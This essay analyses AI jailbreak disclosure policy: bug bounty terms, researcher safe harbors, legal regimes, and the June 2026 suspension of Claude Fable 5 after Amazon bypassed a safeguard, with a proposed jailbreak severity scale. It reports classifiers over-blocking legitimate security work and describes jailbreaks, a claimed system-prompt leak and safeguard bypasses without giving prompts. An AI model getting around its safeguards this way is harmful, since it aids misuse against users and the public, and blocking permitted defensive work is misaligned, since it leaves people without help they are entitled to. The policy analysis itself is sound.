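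OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty on March 25. A typical valid report would show that text planted by an attacker can make someone else's AI agent leak private information at least half the time. Testers can also earn rewards for finding ways to evade suspensions and bans, but usually not for getting around a model's refusals.

OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix. The second requirement rules out many jailbreaks, which often have no complete fix. OpenAI excludes the mildest cases because it doesn't want to pay for every prompt that makes ChatGPT swear or repeat something a search engine would find, which is a reason that's easier to accept.

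OpenAI handles some of the most dangerous jailbreaks in private. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 to the first vetted tester who defeated the model's safeguards on five biology questions with a single prompt. OpenAI has since made the program permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. Testers have clear permission, but they can't publish what they find because a nondisclosure agreement covers every prompt, answer and finding.

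OpenAI's general policies don't fill the gap. On its disclosure page, OpenAI encourages good-faith hacking but doesn't promise not to sue, and it refers readers to the bounty program for the rules. Its policy on cataloging software flaws excludes jailbreaks and directs people to other channels.

Under its bounty terms, Anthropic won't take legal action against people who make a good-faith effort to find and report vulnerabilities in line with its policy. Anthropic decides who qualifies in its "sole determination", the discretion that Longpre and colleagues most wanted companies to give up. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but the company asks people to report them by email with enough detail to reproduce them. The terms don't clearly rule out suing someone who sends such a report, though that would be strange, and they don't guarantee that the sender's account will stay open.

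The same terms require bounty testers to open their accounts with a HackerOne email address and add their username to each request. Anthropic could create a technical safe harbor by using these identifiers to recognize people testing its safeguards and having a person review their accounts before any ban. It currently asks for the identifiers only in a program that excludes safeguard testing.

Anthropic has paid for jailbreaks in other programs. One, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, offered up to $25,000 for "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many topics, against a safeguard the company hadn't yet released. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* still lists bounties for classifier flaws, and the company runs a separate reporting program for Claude Fable 5.

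Google's scope is hard to work out. According to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Google has separate reporting channels for content violations and other prompt attacks. A researcher who makes Gemini produce hateful text through an attack planted in a web page might reasonably wonder which to use.

### Three testers with the same jailbreak

Suppose three people discover the same way to make a chatbot write convincing scam messages. One reports it privately to the company and waits. Another posts the prompt online that afternoon without telling the company. The third uses it to defraud people for a month, and claims to have been doing research only after the company closes the account. For HackerOne's statement, assume the company has adopted it and included the chatbot in its scope.

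| Tester | 2024 proposal | HackerOne's statement | Anthropic's bounty terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports privately | Safe from a lawsuit, and the company should restore a suspended account | Safe from a lawsuit, with no promise about the account | Doubtful, because jailbreaks are out of scope |
| Publishes at once | Unprotected, for ignoring the confidentiality period | Unprotected without a report | Unprotected, for publishing before written confirmation |
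| Claims research after the ban | Unprotected | Unprotected if the evidence shows fraud | Unprotected |

Emailing a report of the jailbreak before publishing it could change the outcome for the second tester. HackerOne sets no waiting period, so a report sent an hour before publication would have met the reporting condition. The dispute would then be about whether the publication was designed to avoid harm. Publishing only the success rate probably would qualify, but posting a prompt that anyone can use for fraud would be hard to describe that way. Anthropic's terms don't make that distinction, because Anthropic asks testers not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission.

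The fraudster is an easy case because the fraud has victims. A harder case would be a student who spent a month collecting scam messages for a thesis, never used them, and didn't think of reporting anything until the ban arrived. The student's excuse would sound just like the fraudster's. Under the 2024 proposal, the company could suspend both because neither had registered, and the student would have to appeal. Under HackerOne's statement, the student could still send a report but would have no right to get the account back.

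### Whether a safe harbor gives cover to misuse

A provider might fear that every abuser it catches will claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on what people did, not on who they say they are. Someone who broke the law or the disclosure rules wouldn't qualify once the company or a court looked at the evidence. They borrow this argument from an earlier proposal for research on social media, according to which a safe harbor of this kind wouldn't increase misuse.

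*Frontier AI Auditing* similarly recommends that safe harbors cover both lawsuits and account suspensions without providing "blanket immunity". People who wanted protection would have to show, possibly after a dispute arose, that they had met set conditions. This puts the burden of proof on the researcher, whereas the 2025 proposal would have the company hold back unless it had evidence of a violation. If the student with the thesis had kept poor notes, they could lose protection under the first approach but keep it under the second.

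Judging conduct afterward works well for lawsuits. A company that suspects fraud can investigate for months before it sues, and a false claim to be doing research only adds some legal work. But a ban is meant to stop ongoing harm, and an abuser benefits from every day the company delays.

How much abusers gain by falsely claiming to do research depends on how easily they can replace a banned account. If a jailbreak works on 2% of attempts and the provider normally bans users after 20 attempts, an abuser has about a 33% chance of at least one success. If a claim of research delayed the ban until the 100th attempt, the chance would rise to 87%. But the abuser could also make 100 attempts by using five accounts. If each account costs $20, the false claim saves the $80 they would have spent on four more. The claim would be worth far more if the provider checked identities and kept banned users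 out, although such a provider could also more easily ask researchers to register.

A provider can also keep its safeguards on under a technical safe harbor. Longpre and colleagues ask companies not to penalize testers' accounts, and a classifier can keep blocking dangerous answers while an account stays open. Together with registration, this makes the misuse objection fairly weak for most subjects. The objection is stronger for subjects like biological weapons, where a single success could be disastrous and a provider has good reason to act before hearing the tester's explanation.

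There is little evidence either way. Longpre and colleagues admit that their proposal needs more engagement with counterarguments and more empirical study of the trade-off. A provider could gather some of this evidence by protecting a few hundred registered testers and counting the flaws they report and the cases of abuse.

Judging researchers afterward also leaves honest ones unsure, when they start work, whether they are protected. An independent appeal would reassure them more than adding another sentence about good faith to the policy.

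*Frontier AI Auditing* also warns of what it calls a liability gap. If a law protected auditors from all claims and the developer could blame the auditor, a person harmed by something within the audit's scope might have nobody to sue. A company's own promise is less likely to cause this, because the company can waive only its own claims.

### What European and American law adds

Large providers have made their broadest promise to outside testers in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it.

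The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to these models, and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing or for publishing what they find. Technical retaliation would presumably include closing an account. Evaluators lose the protection if they deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the provider's disclosure procedure, but the provider normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

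This comes close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for in 2024, and the publication limit is much better for researchers than Anthropic's requirement of written confirmation. But providers set the criteria for admitting evaluators, and the promise appears to cover only those they admit, so a student who jailbreaks a model from an ordinary account would probably not be protected.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) pointed out that the US Congress encourages companies to protect security research but doesn't do the same for AI safety research. Stanford HAI urged policymakers to make a safe harbor a top priority.

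State laws on advanced AI haven't provided a safe harbor for AI testing. Disclose.io, a project that promotes standard disclosure terms, reviewed ten bills from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. The bills mainly require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks and report incidents. None makes researchers liable or contains a safe harbor for good-faith security research.

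The review is about people who use AI to test other systems, not people who test the AI. Suppose a hospital hires someone to look for weaknesses in its network, and that person asks a chatbot to interpret a scan. If the chatbot's developer has a legal duty to reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, it has one more reason to refuse, and most of the bills give it no reason to ask whether the hospital agreed to the test. Disclose.io presents this effect as a modest inference, since developers were already refusing such requests. The bills also concern disasters, with thresholds such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which no ordinary security test would approach.

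Connecticut's law handles the hospital's case best because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorization. An authorized test is therefore not an attack that the developer must guard against. But the developer can still refuse to help or close the tester's account. The definition would help even less with jailbreaking, because there it is the developer who has not given authorization.

### Rules that evaluators set for themselves

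Some evaluators have published their own rules rather than wait for providers to act. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, it covers who the evaluators are, what they examined, and what limits they accepted on access and publication. The standard also requires evaluators to publish a policy on how they disclose flaws.

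The nonprofit evaluator Transluce designed its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated on August 27, 2026, to meet that requirement. For security vulnerabilities, Transluce generally warns the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem and both sides agree to wait. It treats a few very serious safeguard failures, including universal jailbreaks, the same way.

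Most problems with a model's behavior, such as flattering users, manipulating them or handling mental health badly, fall into a different category. For these, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer any advance warning. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to depressed users and nobody knows how to stop it, two months of silence would mainly keep those users from choosing a safer product.

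Transluce's rules don't fit well with Anthropic's. Under Transluce's policy, an evaluator who found a universal jailbreak in Claude would report it as a security flaw and normally publish by day 60. Anthropic's bounty excludes jailbreaks, and its terms forbid publishing any vulnerability before written confirmation, however long that takes. An evaluator who followed Transluce's policy could therefore fall outside Anthropic's promise not to sue.

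Transluce also gives developers a reason to protect researchers. It may withhold advance warning of flaws from developers that have no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that have a pattern of retaliating against researchers. Those developers could learn of the flaws only when they become public. The threat is limited because it would also expose the developer's users, and few independent researchers have enough influence to make it. Transluce can also sign confidentiality agreements in exchange for deeper access, and these may override its policy.

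Warning several companies about a flaw is also difficult in practice. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that their forms had from 7 to 53 fields. Only three accepted anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

FLARE-AI is an open-source form for reporting flaws in AI systems, developed with feedback from 49 experts at 32 organizations. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form stops and shows where to report it, because even sending the evidence could be a crime. Otherwise the researcher fills in at least six fields, and the system produces a report that computers can read and sort. The researcher can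 download the report or send it to any number of developers, government agencies and flaw databases at once.

Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. It could make good faith easier to prove, since a dated report to every affected company is strong evidence that the researcher wasn't hiding anything. But the form doesn't give researchers permission to test. A researcher who tried one jailbreak on three companies' models to find out whom to warn, then reported it through the form, would be admitting to each company that they had broken its terms. The form allows anonymous reports, but an anonymous researcher would have to come forward to claim a safe harbor.

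## A test of tolerance: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had bypassed a safeguard on Claude Fable 5. By the next night, Anthropic had withdrawn the model from every customer over a flaw it considered minor. Researchers who report a jailbreak often worry about what the provider will do to them, but this report had consequences for the provider.

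### From release to return

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Fable 5 went to the general public, and its classifiers passed suspicious cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. The launch drew complaints about covert limits on AI development work before anyone in government objected to it.

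*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023. Amazon also sold access to Fable through its cloud business, AWS. That week its researchers found a way past one of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. It is unclear whether the researchers were testing on their own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

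On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day, adding that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's most advanced models. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

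Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both versions. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls, which meant it needed approval to give any foreign national access, even one living in the United States or working for the company. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both versions for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., three days after its release.

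Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On June 26 the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique, and Fable returned on July 1.

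### Three assessments of the same finding

The administration called the bypass a national security threat. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the administration's letter gave no technical details. The company said officials had described the evidence only verbally. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote afterward that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and the government acted reluctantly. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

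Outsiders may not have seen all the evidence. Nolan relays a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the same technique. Semafor couldn't establish the basis for this suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with the company.

Anthropic thought the technique got past a safeguard but gave an attacker almost nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. This is a good way to measure the added danger, but Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake in the answer, and only the few outsiders who had the report could repeat the test.

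Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security and helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty, read the report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she went further than Anthropic by denying that the technique was a bypass. She told The Atlantic that it was "the model working as intended" for defense, and that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Her independence and experience give her opinion weight, although Anthropic chose her and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

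Kahn (2026) writes in Fortune that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that other models could do similar work. Most of them hadn't seen the report, so their letter is better evidence of how much defenders valued the model than of how serious the finding was. Kahn also points out that an attacker could use the same ability to look for flaws.

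Moussouris predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, so a narrow fix was possible. But it concedes that the classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging more often, which is the drawback she had warned about.

The government and Anthropic could have disagreed about the danger even if they agreed about what Fable had produced. Anthropic was judging the answers that Amazon had obtained. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models weren't a comparable threat because they fell short of Mythos's level, which suggests that the official was judging what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed. By that standard, even a harmless bypass is a warning that a worse one may follow. Anthropic replied that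 narrow bypasses are unavoidable and are weak evidence of whether someone can defeat the safeguards more broadly. The Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. No company can meet that standard. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published the same month by the government scientist Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

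### Pliny's public claims

Shortly after the launch, Pliny the Liberator, whom OpenAI had banned and reinstated the year before, announced on X that Fable was "liberated". Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with an alleged copy of the model's hidden system prompt.

Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek, in *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable and the rest contained only general information from public sources. In the company's view, Pliny had got the model past its conversational refusals but hadn't defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. The security expert Bruce Schneier didn't make this distinction in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), writing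 only that someone had bypassed the restriction.

Anthropic dismissed both findings as minor, but only Amazon's led to a shutdown. Pliny's posts were public and covered subjects that sounded at least as alarming as Amazon's. Amazon, however, had a written report, a security team that officials trusted and a chief executive who could reach the Treasury secretary. Officials may have examined Pliny's claims too and found them weak for the reasons Anthropic gave, or they may never have looked at them.

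The spokesperson's definition of a jailbreak is much narrower than the one in Anthropic's contract. The spokesperson said a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something highly dangerous. The usage policy forbids intentionally bypassing guardrails, whatever the result. Pliny could therefore have violated the policy without meeting the spokesperson's definition of a jailbreak. Anthropic had examined the posts closely enough to dispute them, so if it left Pliny's account open, it was probably tolerating a violation it knew about. SecurityWeek doesn't report what happened to the account.

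### A scale from CJS-0 to CJS-4

After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale rates cybersecurity jailbreaks at five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer scores each jailbreak on four axes.

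| Axis | What gives a low score | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers could do the same with existing tools | The output significantly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
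| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public, or might as well be |

The reviewer adds the four scores, and the total determines the level. If the capability gain is zero, the reviewer stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behavior across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and an attack already explained in common tutorials is CJS-0.

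Reviewers may then raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic explains that the formula may underestimate the real risk, for instance when a narrow technique reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, when no fix is likely soon, or when the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another. The rule also limits a conflict of interest, because a company grading a jailbreak of its own model would like the grade to be low. The company can't lower the level after the formula is applied, but it could still score the axes leniently.

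Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained something extremely valuable. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the capability gain is zero, because every scanner already detects it.

This makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, since blocking one route to information that attackers can get elsewhere achieves little. But if five companies' models all give equally dangerous help when jailbroken, each company could point to the other four and score its own problem as zero. The scale would then give no company a reason to fix its model first, even though fixing all five would reduce the harm.

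On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would presumably be CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything in the report. However, if Moussouris was right that nobody could fix the behavior, that would be one of the listed grounds for raising a score, even though she offered it as a reason to leave the model alone.

### What the scale rewards

A jailbreak technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. If the same person posts it online, it gets the full score and may move up a level, even though what it does hasn't changed. This sensibly rewards confidential reporting, because a secret technique is harder for attackers to use. It also gives the provider another reason to want silence, since a secret jailbreak looks less serious in the provider's records.

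A low score could also slow the repair. Anthropic intends to use the scale to calibrate its response, and it promises immediate preliminary mitigations only for the most severe class. A researcher who stays quiet may therefore wait longer for a fix than one who publishes, when a disclosure program should encourage researchers to stay quiet. The outcome also depends on whom Anthropic trusts. It would probably trust Amazon's security team, but a student it doesn't know might keep the secret just as well and get no credit for it.

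The draft is also hard to apply to a technique that is both secret and simple, as Amazon's apparently was. It gives the full score to a method so easy that it "might as well be public" and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. The full score seems more accurate, because other people can find a simple method without being told.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) support the scale but object to developers grading themselves. Companies like to advertise how well their models resist attack, so they have a reason to understate a successful attack. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers, and Gleave's organization tests models for several developers. They would prefer an independent clearinghouse to do the grading. Until one exists, they would like grades to be open to appeal to an outside expert.

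Resilient Cyber's newsletter raises the same worry and adds that the scale resembles CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws. The US government no longer bases its repair deadlines on CVSS scores, which don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what a particular system is for. Similarly, a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot could get the same CJS score as a jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers, although the second could do far more damage. The newsletter's author helped found a competing scale and recommends it as a better place to do this work.

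### An open reporting channel and a wider filter

Anthropic also opened a program on HackerOne for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without signing a nondisclosure agreement, and researchers may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. They may also tell other companies whose models have the same flaw. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. It is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

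These terms are much more open than those of Anthropic's program for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply to join that program, sign a nondisclosure agreement, and get consent before disclosing even a flaw Anthropic has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the suspension gave Anthropic an urgent reason to show that it handled cyber reports well. Another possible reason is that details of a weapons jailbreak are more dangerous to publish, but that wouldn't explain why a researcher needs permission to describe a fixed flaw in general terms.

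Anthropic also made the model stricter when it made reporting easier. The model's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Fable launched with a larger margin than any earlier Claude model, and the classifier Anthropic added in June blocks even more requests.

Some of the blocked work is legitimate. Anthropic lists penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), red teaming and bug bounties among the activities it expects Fable to refuse, although bounty hunters may still report flaws in Fable itself. The company accepts that professionals do this work every day and that only the context separates them from criminals. It plans to keep blocking this work until it can better restrict access to people it knows to be trustworthy.

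The margin also affects people who aren't attacking anything. Resilient Cyber's author asked Fable for recent literature on jailbreaks and was switched to Opus 4.8. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* argues that such blocks hurt the organizations that most need help, because few of them will ever qualify for Mythos. Moussouris expects other American developers to block too much as well, for fear of facing export controls next.

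Neither Anthropic nor its critics have published the share of harmless requests that Fable blocks, so it is hard to tell how seriously the new classifier hinders legitimate work. AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* takes a more positive view of the new guardrails, which Amazon's own red team helped improve, and says they keep significant new security capabilities from adversaries while preserving much stronger reasoning in most other fields. Anthropic can also loosen its safeguards, as it did in August when it cut Fable's biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). That change didn't cover cybersecurity, and Fable still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

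### When someone else decides what is minor

A provider that thinks a jailbreak is harmless can leave both the flaw and the tester's account alone. The suspension gives it a reason to consider what an outsider might do with the same finding. Let *h* be the harm that the provider expects from the flaw itself, *g* the chance that the finding leads the government to suspend the model, *S* the cost of a suspension, and *c* the cost of a fix, including the harmless requests it would block. The provider gains by fixing the flaw if

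*h* + *g* × *S* > *c*

Suppose a flaw would do $100,000 of harm and cost $5 million to fix. A provider considering only the harm would leave it alone. But if a suspension would cost $1 billion, even a 1% chance of one adds $10 million to the expected cost of leaving the flaw in place, so the provider should fix it even if it rightly considers the flaw trivial. Anthropic made a similar decision, though only after the suspension. It described the behavior in Amazon's report as routine defensive work and blocked it anyway.

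Fear of an unexpected call from the US government can make a provider either more or less friendly to testers. A company with that fear should want to hear about every jailbreak first, which favors an open reporting channel and lenient treatment of those who use it. But it may also want fewer people looking for jailbreaks, or want those who look to sign nondisclosure agreements. Anthropic's changes mostly made it friendlier to testers but stricter about prompts.

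The main change for testers is that a report they make privately to a provider may not stay private. Anthropic has promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. A researcher who emails the company about a modest flaw could start a process that ends with everyone, including the researcher, losing access to the model. Some will see that as a reason to keep quiet, but others may find it useful because a provider can no longer safely ignore a report they might take elsewhere. People with Jassy's contacts have most of that leverage, and an unknown tester would probably have to publish to get officials' attention.

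Providers may also become more careful about whom they consult and what they volunteer. A responsible company ought to get an outside opinion on severity, but Kahn reports that an unnamed source told Axios that showing the report to Moussouris might have made matters worse, because the administration considered her a "radical Democrat". Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Anthropic instead promised officials earlier access to its models, but it was negotiating for the return of its best product at the time.

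### Other explanations for the order

The administration already distrusted Anthropic when it received Amazon's report. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that, after the government approved a list of Mythos users, Anthropic added about 50 organizations, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute had anything to do with the order.

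Without that history, the same finding might have led only to a phone call. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. By Anthropic's reasoning, that is a far more serious kind of finding, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe no order to withdraw the model. However, the government was cautious with OpenAI too, and had asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

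One suspension is not enough to estimate *g*, the chance that a modest finding leads to a model's suspension. This was the first time the United States had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use, and it may not be able to do so again in the same way. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because it relied on powers that lawmakers hadn't designed for models people use over the internet. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so no court ruled on that argument. A similar order against a company on good terms with the White House would be much better evidence that the jailbreak, rather than the company's politics, had provoked the government.
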